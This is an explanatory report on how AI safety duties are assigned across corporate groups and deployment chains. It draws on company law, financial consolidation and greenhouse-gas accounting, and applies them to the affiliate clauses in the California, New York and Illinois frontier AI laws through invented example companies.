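# Which company in a corporate group or supply chain carries AI safety obligations

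## Companies, corporate groups and the path from developer to user

AI safety obligations are duties that laws and voluntary commitments place on the companies that make and sell advanced AI models. A company may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for handling the risks, report serious incidents or protect the model from theft. Each duty has to fall on a particular company, and for most advanced models several companies could carry it. The company that trains a model may belong to another company, run the model on a third company's computers and reach most of its users through a fourth company's product. Some of these companies are linked by ownership and others only by contracts.

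An invented group makes the relations easier to follow. Alder Holdings sits at the top and employs a few dozen lawyers and accountants. Alder Labs trains a large language model. Alder Sales signs up the customers. Birch Cloud, an outside company, rents out computing power, resells the Alder model to its own customers and has bought a stake in the lab. With one vote to each share, the ownership looks like this:

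```
Alder Holdings             -- 100% -->  Alder Sales
Alder Holdings             --  60% -->  Alder Labs
Birch Cloud                --  26% -->  Alder Labs
Staff and small investors  --  14% -->  Alder Labs
```

### Why a duty on the lab does not bind its parent

Alder Labs is a legal entity, so it can own property, sign contracts, owe duties and pay fines in its own name. Lawyers call this separate legal personality. Limited liability usually comes with it, so if the lab runs out of money, its shareholders lose what they paid for their shares and, with rare exceptions, no more. In the 1890s the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the principle even to a boot maker who held 20,001 of his company's 20,007 shares. When the company failed, its creditors could not make him pay its debts.

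So a statute that requires Alder Labs to report incidents does not, by itself, require Alder Holdings to do anything, and the regulator will write to the lab about compliance. Alder Holdings still has a good financial reason to make sure the lab complies, since a fine would lower the value of its shares, and it has the power to replace the lab's directors.

A parent, the company that controls another, can still end up paying. The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods et al* (1998). The federal government wanted CPC International to pay, under a 1980 hazardous-waste law, for cleaning up a chemical plant that had belonged to its defunct subsidiary, Ott. The trial court held CPC liable because it had picked Ott's board, filled Ott's senior jobs with CPC officials and helped shape Ott's environmental policy. The US Supreme Court thought this put far too much weight on ownership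 and board seats. CPC could be liable for Ott's acts only if someone had misused the corporate form, most notably for fraud, in which case courts "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the owner liable for the company's conduct. Otherwise CPC could be liable only for its own acts, if it had itself run the plant, particularly the work that involved leaking or dumping waste or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

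Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* summarized the ruling as making a parent liable for running its subsidiary's facility, but not for running the subsidiary itself. In the *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (1998), the head of the Justice Department's environment division welcomed the ruling as confirming that polluters should pay for the pollution they cause. The distinction applies to AI only by analogy, but it would let Alder Holdings appoint the lab's directors and approve its budget without taking on the lab's duties. If an Alder Holdings executive decides to ship a model before the safety tests finish, that starts to look like running the facility.

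English law reaches a similar result through negligence. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued the British parent of a copper-mining company. The UK Supreme Court started from the principle that a parent owes outsiders no duty of care merely because its subsidiary has affected them, according to White & Case's *Supreme Court finds that UK-domiciled parent company may owe duty of care*. A LexBlog summary explains that owning shares may let a parent take over the management of a subsidiary's business but does not oblige it to. Whether the parent owes a duty depends on how far it takes over that management in practice.

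In November 2025 the High Court in London held BHP's parent companies liable for the collapse of the Fundão dam in Brazil, which killed 19 people in November 2015. The case had more than 620,000 claimants. BHP and Vale, both mining companies, each owned half of the mine's operator, a joint venture called Samarco. Serle Court, barristers' chambers whose members acted for the claimants, summarises the court's reasons in *Município de Mariana v BHP*. The court found that BHP and Vale controlled and operated Samarco, and that BHP took part in its business at every level, down to "detailed operational matters". BHP had also assumed responsibility for managing the dam's risks, and it had invested heavily and profited.

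BHP's shareholding alone would not have made it liable, because the experts agreed that a controlling shareholder's power was relevant but could not justify liability "without more", according to the judge's later ruling on costs and permission to appeal (O'Farrell, 2026, *Município de Mariana v BHP*). In May 2026, BHP failed to get permission to appeal. But the liability arises under Brazilian law (Clifford Chance, 2026, *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction?*), so the case is a weak guide to what English law would require of a parent company.

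Which companies were held liable for the Mariana dam collapse depended on the kind of liability. In the criminal case, Fonseca (2026) reported in *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* that a Brazilian appeals court had convicted Samarco and three former managers, while Samarco's owners, BHP and Vale, stayed acquitted.

### How much ownership amounts to control

Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a company is a subsidiary of another company that holds a majority of its votes. It is also a subsidiary of a company that is a member of it and can either appoint or remove most of its board, or control most of its votes alone under an agreement with other members. A subsidiary's own subsidiaries also count as subsidiaries of the parent. Alder Labs and Alder Sales both qualify. Alder Sales is also wholly owned, because nobody outside the group holds a share in it.

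The lab and the sales company are affiliates because one parent controls both, even though neither owns any part of the other. Definitions of "affiliate" vary in detail, and the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each have their own affiliate clause. An older US federal rule, eCFR's *§ 1508.905 Affiliate*, includes interlocking management and shared facilities among the signs of control. Birch Cloud is a minority investor, with too few shares in the lab to control it. A joint venture like Samarco is harder to classify because neither owner has a majority, so Samarco had no parent if control is judged by votes alone.

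A majority of the votes is therefore only the first grade of control. UK merger law, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies, has the clearest grades, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* describes all three. The first, legal control, generally means holding more than 50% of the votes, as Alder Holdings does in both subsidiaries.

De facto control means that one company can decide another's commercial policy alone with less than half the votes. This happens when there are many other owners and not all of them vote. Compliance India's *Case Study* describes an investor with 48% of a company in which nobody else holds more than 1%. Recent meetings drew 70% of the votes, and one drew 78%. A majority therefore required just over 35% of all votes, or just over 39% at the busiest meeting, so the investor's 48% was enough. Similarly, Alder Holdings could sell a fifth of its 60%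 stake in the lab, leaving it with 48%, and very likely still run the lab. Birch and the small investors could outvote it only if nearly all of them voted together against it.

Material influence, the weakest grade, is the power to affect another company's policy without dictating it. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025) gives two cases below 20%: BSkyB's 17.9% stake in the broadcaster ITV in 2007 and Amazon's roughly 16% stake in the delivery firm Deliveroo in 2020. Such small stakes can matter because they can give an investor a veto. The law firm Ashurst notes that the CMA looks at whether an investor can block special resolutions, the major decisions that need 75% of the votes cast. A 17.9% stake is just enough to block one at a meeting that draws 70% of the votes, while Birch's 26% is enough at any meeting.

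Other regimes set a higher threshold. Clifford Chance, in comments on the CMA's draft guidance, noted that the European Commission treats the power to block special resolutions as ordinary protection for a minority investor, whereas the CMA treats it as material influence. US securities rules, in the text that Casemine reproduces, define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. A veto alone hardly meets that definition, though a contract might. So Birch's 26% stake may give it material influence over Alder Labs under UK merger rules but not control under the EU or US rules. The low UK threshold makes sense for merger review, where it only allows the regulator to examine the deal, but a veto is not a good enough reason to make Birch responsible for how the lab tests its models.

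### From the training run to the user

Birch is also connected to the model as a link in the deployment chain, the sequence of companies through which a model passes from its developer to its users. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) opens with a short chain in which one organisation trains a language model and the maker of a healthcare app fine-tunes it, or trains it further on its own data. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds platform operators and the businesses that deploy the finished system. Splitting the chain more finely gives seven steps. The "weights" below are the numbers that training produces; anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

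| Step | Who does it in the example | What that company can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Alder Labs | Training data, test results, early signs of danger | The model itself, and whether to release it |
| Holding the weights | Alder Labs, with a copy at Birch Cloud | Who opens or copies the files | Security and access |
| Hosting | Birch Cloud | Traffic, and prompts and answers if the contract allows | Filters, capacity, whether the service stays on |
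| Resale | Alder Sales and Birch Cloud | Who the customers are and how much they use | Contract terms, and which customers to accept or drop |
| Fine-tuning | A maker of hospital software | Its own added data and the altered model's answers | The model's behaviour, sometimes including its safeguards |
| Building into a product | The same software maker | Its own instructions to the model and its product's logs | Those instructions, the tools the model can use, the user's screen |
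| Serving users | A hospital | What staff ask, and what happens to patients | Who uses the product, for what, and whether to stop |

Contracts change how much control each company has over the model. Alder Labs might give Birch a copy of the weights or only let it forward requests to the model, and a customer who fine-tunes through the lab's service never receives the weights. If the lab puts the weights online for anyone to download, it cannot see most later use or recall the copies.

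According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), each company can generally see and control only the components it manages, even though a change in one component can alter how others behave. System prompts, the standing instructions that a company puts in front of every user's question, are an example. *Position is Power* (2025) says that each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt and sees only what it added. The hospital software could therefore run on instructions from two or three companies, none of which has read the whole set. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that a company can see little of the chain beyond the partners it has contracts with, a limit it calls the "accountability horizon", a term from Cobbe and colleagues.

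Suppose the hospital's assistant starts to suggest wrong doses. The hospital sees the harm. The software maker can check its instructions and fine-tuning data, and Birch can check its filters. Alder Labs may be the only company able to trace the fault to the original training, but it will hear about the problem only if somebody further down the chain reports it. The company at the end of the chain, in turn, may not know the risks it is supposed to manage, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when several companies' parts are combined, so nobody could have found them earlier.

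The same paper concludes that placing responsibility for the whole outcome on one member of the chain becomes "doctrinally incoherent". That seems correct in the case of the wrong dose, to which four companies may have contributed. It is less convincing for narrower duties, such as publishing a safety plan or securing model weights, because Alder Labs can do these without anyone's help.

### Whose size counts, who must act, who pays

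*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the basic design problem for regulation as deciding "which entities must comply with which obligations". For a corporate group, this involves three questions, and the answer to each can be a different company.

Many rules apply only above a size threshold, so that small firms escape the heaviest duties. The *California Report* found that AI-specific thresholds, as of January 2025, mostly measured the computation used to train a model. That computation belongs to one training run, and so usually to one lab, whereas revenue is easier to spread across a group's companies. Suppose Alder Labs took in $50 million last year and Alder Sales took in $600 million. A $500 million revenue threshold would not cover the lab if the law counted only the lab's own revenue, but it would if the law added in affiliates' revenue, as the three US state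 laws do.

Adding the revenues together does not settle which company must perform the duty. Alder Sales supplies the revenue that puts the lab over the threshold, but it has no researchers and could not test a model for dangerous abilities even if a regulator ordered it to. If Alder Labs bears both the duty and the fine, but the group keeps its cash in Alder Sales, the regulator may win its case and collect very little. In American courts, the doctrine of enterprise liability sometimes lets a claimant reach the richer sister company, but nobody drafting a safety law should count on it.

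These questions involve two ways of attributing a duty to a company. Attribution by control depends on ownership, votes and other powers to direct a company. It connects Alder Labs to Alder Holdings and Alder Sales, but leaves out the software maker and the hospital. Attribution by role depends on who trained, hosted, sold, changed or used the model. It brings in the software maker, the hospital and Birch, but leaves out Alder Holdings unless it does one of those things itself. *Bestfoods* allows for that case, since a parent that runs the plant is liable as its operator, regardless of its shareholding.

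The EU AI Act assigns obligations mainly by role. Its "provider" is, roughly, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the Act's rule that a later company which substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The paper proposes going further, with a public register of who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the records of the system's conduct, and liability for whoever controls the layer that failed. "Control" here means control of a technology, not of a company. Birch controls the servers but not Alder Labs, so if a rule doesn't specify which kind of control it means, Birch's lawyers will be able to dispute whether it covers Birch.

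Each method has a loophole. A group can avoid a strict majority test by cutting its stake to 49% and operating as before, which is why legislators use vaguer words like "influence". A group can weaken a role-based rule by moving the training into a subsidiary that then carries all the duties but has few staff and no money to meet them.

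## How financial and emissions reports decide what belongs to a group

Accountants encountered both of these loopholes long before anyone regulated AI. A company that wants to keep a subsidiary's debts out of its accounts can cut its stake to 49%, or borrow through a company that has little capital and is formally owned by somebody else. The owner of a high-emission power plant can try the same methods to lower its reported emissions. As a result, the standards for financial and greenhouse gas reports probably contain the most detailed rules on consolidation, which means treating several legal entities as one in a report.

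### Control in the financial accounts

Listed companies in the EU, the UK and many other countries prepare their group accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The standard on consolidation, IFRS 10, took effect in 2013, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS 10 — Consolidated Financial Statements*. It has a single test of control, which IFRS Community's *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)* breaks into parts. An investor controls another entity if it has all of these:

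- power over the entity
- exposure, or rights, to variable returns from its involvement with the entity
- the ability to use its power to affect the size of those returns

Power here means a present right to direct the activities that significantly affect the entity's returns. Alder Holdings easily meets the control test. Its 60% of the votes lets it choose the lab's directors, its dividends and the value of its shares depend on how the lab performs, and the directors it chooses can make the lab more or less profitable. De facto control is also enough, so a parent that cuts its stake to 48% may still have to include the subsidiary in its accounts. A fund manager who votes other people's shares for a flat fee doesn't meet the test, because the manager uses that power for someone else's benefit.

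Once Alder Holdings controls the lab, its group accounts include all of the lab's revenue, costs, assets and debts, even though it owns only 60% of the lab. If the lab loses $100 million, the group accounts include the whole loss, and a separate line shows the other owners' $40 million share. Accountants also cancel out sales between members of the group. Suppose the lab's $50 million of revenue consisted entirely of licence fees from Alder Sales, which took in $600 million from customers. The group's revenue would be $600 million, not the $650 million total of the two companies' figures. If a group's revenue is close to a legal threshold, cancelling out internal sales could determine whether the law applies.

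BDO's guide to the standard describes an exception for investment entities. A venture fund that owns all of an AI lab and plans to sell it at a profit would normally show the lab as one investment at its current value rather than consolidate it, even if the fund has complete control of the lab.

American companies follow the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rules, which are based on majority voting control but add a separate test for variable interest entities. The board introduced that test in 2003, after the energy company Enron had used special-purpose companies to keep debt off its balance sheet. Under the practice of the time, an outside investment of as little as 3% of such a company's assets could be enough to keep it out of Enron's accounts.

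A variable interest entity is, roughly, a company with too little equity to finance itself without further support, or one whose shareholders lack the usual power, risks or rewards. Another company must consolidate it if that company has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to its economic performance and a potentially significant share of its losses or benefits. The consolidating company does not need to own shares. Alibaba, for example, consolidates Chinese companies whose shares belong to other people, because contracts let it direct those companies and receive their profits.

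Suppose a charity puts $5 million into a new company, Alder Compute, and owns all its shares. Alder Compute borrows $500 million to buy chips. Alder Labs guarantees the loan and decides what to run on the chips. Alder Labs would almost certainly have to consolidate Alder Compute, even though the charity has every vote. A rule based only on votes would treat the two companies as unrelated.

The American test also has a gap, because no company consolidates an entity when several unrelated companies share power over it and none can direct it alone.

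### When an investor has influence but not control

Birch Cloud's 26% stake in Alder Labs falls into a middle category called significant influence, the power to take part in an entity's policy decisions without controlling them. Under both IFRS and US accounting rules, an investor with 20% or more of the votes is presumed to have significant influence unless shown otherwise.

Birch would then use the equity method. It would record the stake at what it paid, add its share of the lab's later profits, and subtract its share of any losses and the dividends it receives. If Birch paid $260 million and the lab then lost $100 million, Birch would report a $26 million loss and a stake worth $234 million. Birch would not include the lab's revenue or debts line by line in its own accounts. Microsoft has accounted for its stake in OpenAI this way.

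This is a sensible summary for Birch's shareholders, who want to know how the investment affects their money. It is nearly useless to a safety regulator, because a single line for a 26% stake in a lab doesn't show whether Birch also holds a copy of the model's weights or could switch off the servers.

### Three ways to count a group's emissions

The most widely used rules for reporting company emissions come from GHG Protocol, a partnership that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development convene. Under its *Corporate Standard*, whose current edition dates from 2004, a company first sets its organizational boundary by deciding which operations belong to it. It then sorts the emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys and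 uses, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions along its chain of suppliers and customers.

For the organizational boundary, a company can choose among three approaches:

- **Equity share.** The company counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest in an operation, which is normally its percentage of ownership.
- **Financial control.** The company counts 100% of the emissions if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies with a view to gaining economic benefits from it, and otherwise none.
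- **Operational control.** The company counts 100% if it or a subsidiary has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies" at the operation, and otherwise none.

Percentages multiply down a chain of ownership. In the standard's example, an invented chemicals group called Holland Industries owns 83% of a company that owns half of a joint venture, so Holland's equity share of the venture's emissions is 41.5%.

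Oil companies have chosen different methods. When the standard came out, BP reported by equity share, including operations that other companies ran. Shell reported by operational control because a group in its industry may run a venture in which it owns less than half. It may also own most of a venture but be unable to run it, since a minority partner has a veto on the board.

The standard's guidance on choosing an approach is useful for AI because it separates the company that must act from the company that ends up paying. Regulators usually use operational control, since the operator generally has the duty to comply. The EU's emissions trading scheme, for instance, gives permits to the companies that operate installations. But a group company that owns a share of the operation or controls it financially often ends up paying, so the guidance favours equity share and financial control for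 judging financial risk.

### A joint venture that emits 100,000 tonnes

Two invented companies, Cedar and Dogwood, own a chemical plant together. Cedar has 60% and Dogwood 40%. Cedar treats the plant as a subsidiary in its financial accounts, but Dogwood, the minority partner, runs it and sets its operating policies. The plant emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Counting only these direct emissions, the partners would report:

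| If both partners use | Cedar (60%) | Dogwood (40%, operator) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equity share | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Financial control | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Operational control | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Each approach gives the right total as long as both partners use it. But the 2004 standard lets each company choose for itself, and the totals then go wrong in both directions:

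| Combined tonnes reported | Dogwood uses equity share | Dogwood uses financial control | Dogwood uses operational control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Cedar uses equity share** | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| **Cedar uses financial control** | 140,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| **Cedar uses operational control** | 40,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

In the worst case for completeness, both companies follow the rules and still leave the plant's 100,000 tonnes out of their direct emissions, because Cedar correctly reports that it doesn't operate the plant and Dogwood correctly reports that it doesn't control it financially. The GHG Protocol accepts some double counting in voluntary reports if companies disclose their approach, but not in trading schemes, where two companies could claim the same tonne.

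The example assumes that Cedar has financial control, which a 60% stake doesn't guarantee. Holland Industries owns 56% of Nallo but counts none of Nallo's emissions under either control approach, because its accounts treat Nallo as an associate and Nallo sets its own operating policies. If Cedar and Dogwood had joint financial control, each would report its equity share, which is 60,000 tonnes for Cedar and 40,000 for Dogwood. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* describes this as the only exception to the rule that whoever has financial control counts everything. If the plant's own management set its operating policies, its emissions would be missing from both partners' reports under operational control, even though both used the same method.

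GHG Protocol is now revising these options. Its *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) would drop the equity share approach, which only 2% of companies publicly disclosing to the reporting platform CDP used in 2023. It would recommend financial control, defined so that a company counts whatever it consolidates in its financial statements. Companies could still choose operational control but would have to explain why. The draft recommends but does not require that the explanation compare what each approach covers.

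Dropping equity share would remove five of the nine combinations in the table but leave the two with the worst results, 200,000 tonnes and zero. The recommendation to use financial control should make those two results rarer. The draft also recommends that a company separately report emissions it controls operationally but not financially, if its main figures would otherwise give an incomplete picture. Dogwood would then report zero in its main inventory and 100,000 tonnes separately.

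Tying emissions to the accounts would change how partners report emissions from a venture they jointly control. The 2004 standard was based on the assumption that each partner included its share of the venture in its accounts. Under today's IFRS, partners use the equity method for most joint ventures and do not consolidate them, so under the draft both would report zero direct emissions from a jointly controlled plant. Their shares of the plant's emissions, 60,000 and 40,000 tonnes, would move to Scope 3 as investments.

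None of this is final, but in July 2026 the plan was still to recommend financial control and keep operational control as a stand-alone option, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026). The timetable has slipped by about a year, mainly because GHG Protocol is now writing the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) schedules public consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. Until then, companies can choose any of the three approaches.

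### Why a control boundary needed Scope 3

Even when applied consistently, a boundary based on ownership or control leaves out most of the emissions some companies cause. DHL Express Nordic, a delivery business, found that 98% of its emissions in Sweden came from transport firms it had hired. The engineering company ABB calculated that customers' use of one of its motor drives caused about 99% of the drive's lifetime emissions. Such a boundary would exclude the hired trucks from DHL's own emissions and the customers' electricity from ABB's, even though DHL chooses the carriers and ABB designs the drive.

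The 2004 standard made Scope 3 optional and let companies choose which parts to report. In 2011 a supplement, GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, divided Scope 3 into 15 categories, including purchased goods, business travel, the use of sold products and investments. Companies that adopt the supplement must report Scope 3, and the draft revision would make it compulsory for everyone who follows the main standard. Compulsory reporting would account for the missing tonnes wherever the Cedar and Dogwood table has a gap, because each partner that leaves the plant out of its direct emissions would report its ownership share of the plant's emissions under investments.

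Scope 3 deliberately counts the same emissions several times. When somebody runs an electrical appliance, the power company can switch to cleaner fuel, the manufacturer can make the appliance more efficient, the shop can stock better models and the owner can use it less. Each counts the emissions because each can cut them in a different way. As a result, nobody can add up Scope 3 figures across companies to get a regional total.

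Scope 3 also makes outsourcing visible. Suppose Alder Labs trains its models in its own data centre and then moves the work to Birch's. The emissions from training electricity move from Alder's Scope 2 to its Scope 3. If Birch's data centre is equally efficient and uses the same sort of power, total emissions stay the same, but anyone who reads only Alder's Scope 1 and 2 figures will see a large cut.

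Companies that follow GHG Protocol measure their progress against a base year. If outsourcing moves a significant amount of emissions out of a company, the company must recalculate its base year so that the move doesn't appear as a cut. The revision may state explicitly that shifts between scopes also apply to the base year. In a poll reported in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026), 19 of 36 working group members wanted this as a requirement and 11 as a recommendation. One member pointed out that a company may not have old data detailed enough to isolate the activity it later outsourced.

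Leasing causes a similar problem because a company that sells its machines and leases them back may report lower Scope 1 and 2 emissions while running the same machines. The working group has not agreed on a fix. In GHG Protocol's July poll, 13 of 42 members wanted the treatment of leased assets to follow the balance sheet, 9 wanted it to follow the right to use the asset, 12 wanted it to depend on the company's chosen approach, and 8 abstained.

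### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Suppose Cedar and Dogwood own an AI lab instead of a chemical plant, with the same shares and Dogwood in charge of daily work. A law requires somebody to test the lab's new model for dangerous abilities before release. Equity share would assign Cedar 60% of that duty, but a duty to run a test can't be divided by ownership the way emissions can.

Ownership shares remain a reasonable way to split costs. Fines, compensation and insurance premiums can be divided just as tonnes of emissions can, so Cedar can pay 60% of the bill. The work of testing can also be divided, with Cedar's staff checking whether the model can help with cyberattacks and Dogwood's checking whether it can help with biological weapons. But somebody has to make sure that the two halves cover everything, decide whether the results are good enough, and hold back the release if they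 aren't. That job can't be split by ownership percentage, and neither can an order to stop using a model. If Dogwood holds the weights and runs the servers, an order addressed to Cedar works only if Cedar can make Dogwood obey.

Errors also have different consequences in emissions reporting and AI safety. Double counting is a serious fault in an emissions trading scheme. When two companies test the same model, they waste some money, but the second may catch something the first missed. There is still a risk that each will do a sloppy job because it expects the other to be careful. For AI safety, the zero in the Cedar and Dogwood table is the more worrying result. If both partners leave a plant out of their emissions reports, they can publish corrected figures the next year, but if neither tests a model, it is released untested, and a later correction can't undo that.

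Financial control is a poor guide to who should do the testing, because it depends on returns as well as power. Someone who runs a lab for a flat fee has no variable returns and so wouldn't consolidate it, but may be the only one able to delay a launch. Operational control is a much better guide, but "operating policies" is too broad a phrase for AI, since one company may set the rules for training while another sets the rules for access to the model. A safety law would have to base obligations on who controls the particular activity.

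Consolidation also doesn't transfer legal duties between companies. Alder Holdings' group accounts include every dollar the lab owes, but limited liability still protects Alder Holdings from the lab's creditors. Similarly, a group-wide safety report wouldn't make the parent responsible for what it reported unless a law or contract did.

AI safety rules can borrow mostly reporting discipline from financial and emissions standards. A group that publishes a safety statement should name the companies and models the statement covers and give the test it used to decide what to include. This matters more where the law exempts a subsidiary from reporting because its parent's report covers it. The GHG Protocol's draft rule that companies explain any departure from the recommended approach is also worth copying. Under such a rule, if Alder Holdings drew its boundary by share ownership, it would have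 to say why. It should also list any lab that it runs for someone else and has left out.

It should then use the same method at every level of the group. Otherwise Alder could include Birch's well-guarded servers when it describes how it protects the weights, but exclude them as another company's when it counts security incidents. Similar to the base-year rule, when a group moves a model or a testing team to another company, the model's test results and incident history should move into the new company's records, so that the model's record doesn't start over.

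Birch, the software maker and the hospital stay outside Alder's boundary and need a separate account, as suppliers and customers do in Scope 3. This account would list who hosts, resells or can alter the model, and what each has agreed to do. Several companies can appear in it for the same risk, just as several can count the same tonne of emissions, because they can address the risk in different ways. The hospital can stop using a faulty assistant, but only the lab can retrain the model. Those companies have to supply the information. DHL Express Nordic got its figures by making data on vehicles, distances and fuel efficiency part of how it paid its carriers, and Alder Labs could make incident reports a condition of access to its model.

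## The affiliate clause in the California, New York and Illinois laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for the companies that train the most advanced AI models. All three laws use the whole corporate group's revenue to decide whether a developer is large, but they place the duties on the company that trained the model.

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and then signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still lists a $100 million computing-cost test for New York, which the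 March version dropped. Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but its heaviest duties don't apply until 2028.

Each law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is a person that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

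| | Who it applies to | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Frontier AI framework, published and followed | Large ones | Since 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Statement of who owns the developer | Large ones | No | Every two years | Every year |
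| Independent audit | Large ones | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | Large ones | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A theft of model weights that leads to a death is one example of a critical safety incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

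A lab below the revenue threshold that hides an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general can't seek these fines from it (bottom row of the table). Whether a lab faces any fine can therefore depend on the affiliate clause.

### Control without a percentage

All three laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, directly or through intermediaries. The definition appears in the California act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of the laws defines control. A court might well borrow the test in US securities rules, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies, but the state laws don't require it to.

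The lack of a percentage may be deliberate, at least in New York and Illinois. Both laws use thresholds of 5% and 50% in their rules on disclosing owners, so the drafters could easily have set one for control. Without a fixed threshold, companies cannot avoid the affiliate clause simply by keeping a stake at 49%, but it is also harder for a lab to know whether it is covered.

California has a process that could fix the undefined control test. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer so that it covers "well-resourced" ones. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check, both of which are difficult when control is undefined. But it can only make recommendations. An earlier draft let the attorney general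 adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's new AI office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, so it may be the first to define control.

California's lawmakers also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. This makes the affiliate clause more important, because fewer labs reach the higher threshold on their own revenue. Yet some legal summaries, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describe a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, without mentioning affiliates. A small lab in a large group could read either and wrongly conclude that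 the heavier duties don't apply to it.

### Four labs and the $500 million test

Suppose each of these labs has trained a model above the computing threshold:

| Lab | Its own revenue | Other companies' revenue | Is it a large frontier developer? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A retail group owns all of it | $5 million | $30 billion | Yes |
| A cloud company owns 30% of it | $80 million | $50 billion | Only if the cloud company controls it |
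| Cedar and Dogwood each own half of it | $40 million | $300 million and $400 million | Only if both owners count as controlling it |
| Alder Labs, which sells through Alder Sales | $60 million | $480 million | Yes, unless sales between the two cancel out |

**The retailer's lab** clearly has to publish a framework, because the retailer controls it and their revenues therefore count together. The retailer itself doesn't have to publish one, because it hasn't trained a model.

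The laws don't settle whether the revenue test counts the affiliates a company has now or those it had when the money came in. Suppose the retailer sells the lab to its staff in December 2027. If the test counts current affiliates, then in January 2028 the lab's only revenue for the previous year is its own $5 million. If it counts the earlier affiliates, the lab still counts as large for another year. When a large company buys a lab, Illinois at least delays the audit duty until 90 days after the lab first qualifies as large.

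**The lab with a 30% investor** is the case lawyers will argue about. The law firm Steptoe reads California's affiliates as "potentially including major investors". Steptoe is right that a 30% investor could be an affiliate, since it might have de facto control or a contract that lets it set the lab's policies, but the size of its stake alone isn't enough. If somebody else holds a majority, as Alder Holdings does in Alder Labs, a 30% investor will rarely control the lab, even if it has a veto.

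A broad reading would also have odd results. If a 30% stake always meant control, two rival labs with the same 30% investor would be affiliates of each other, because they would be under common control. Most 30% investors are therefore probably not affiliates, and this lab would count as large only with proof of something more than the shareholding. If the investor is an affiliate, its $50 billion moves the lab into the upper tier, but the investor itself takes on no duties.

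**The joint venture** has four possible totals, depending on who controls the lab. The total is $40 million if neither owner does, $340 million if only Cedar does, $440 million if only Dogwood does, and $740 million if they control it jointly. Only the last is over the threshold. Judged by votes alone, neither owner controls the lab, as with Samarco. But if the two have agreed to run it together, it would be strange to say that neither controls it.

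Alder Labs earns its $60 million entirely from licence fees paid by Alder Sales. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $540 million, but the group accounts cancel out the licence fees and show $480 million. The laws apply to the gross revenues of a developer and its affiliates "collectively", which could mean either figure. The attorney general would argue that each company's gross revenue counts in full, and Alder's lawyers would point to the group accounts. Alder's lawyers have the better argument, because counting the same customer's dollar twice seems hard to defend when the aim is to measure a developer's resources. A careful company this close to the threshold would comply anyway.

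Whichever total is right, Alder Sales has none of the developer's duties because it hasn't trained any models, even though it signs up every customer and receives every complaint.

### When a sister company receives the model

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Deploying a model means making it available to a "third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, and Illinois adds research to that exception. None of the three laws defines "third party".

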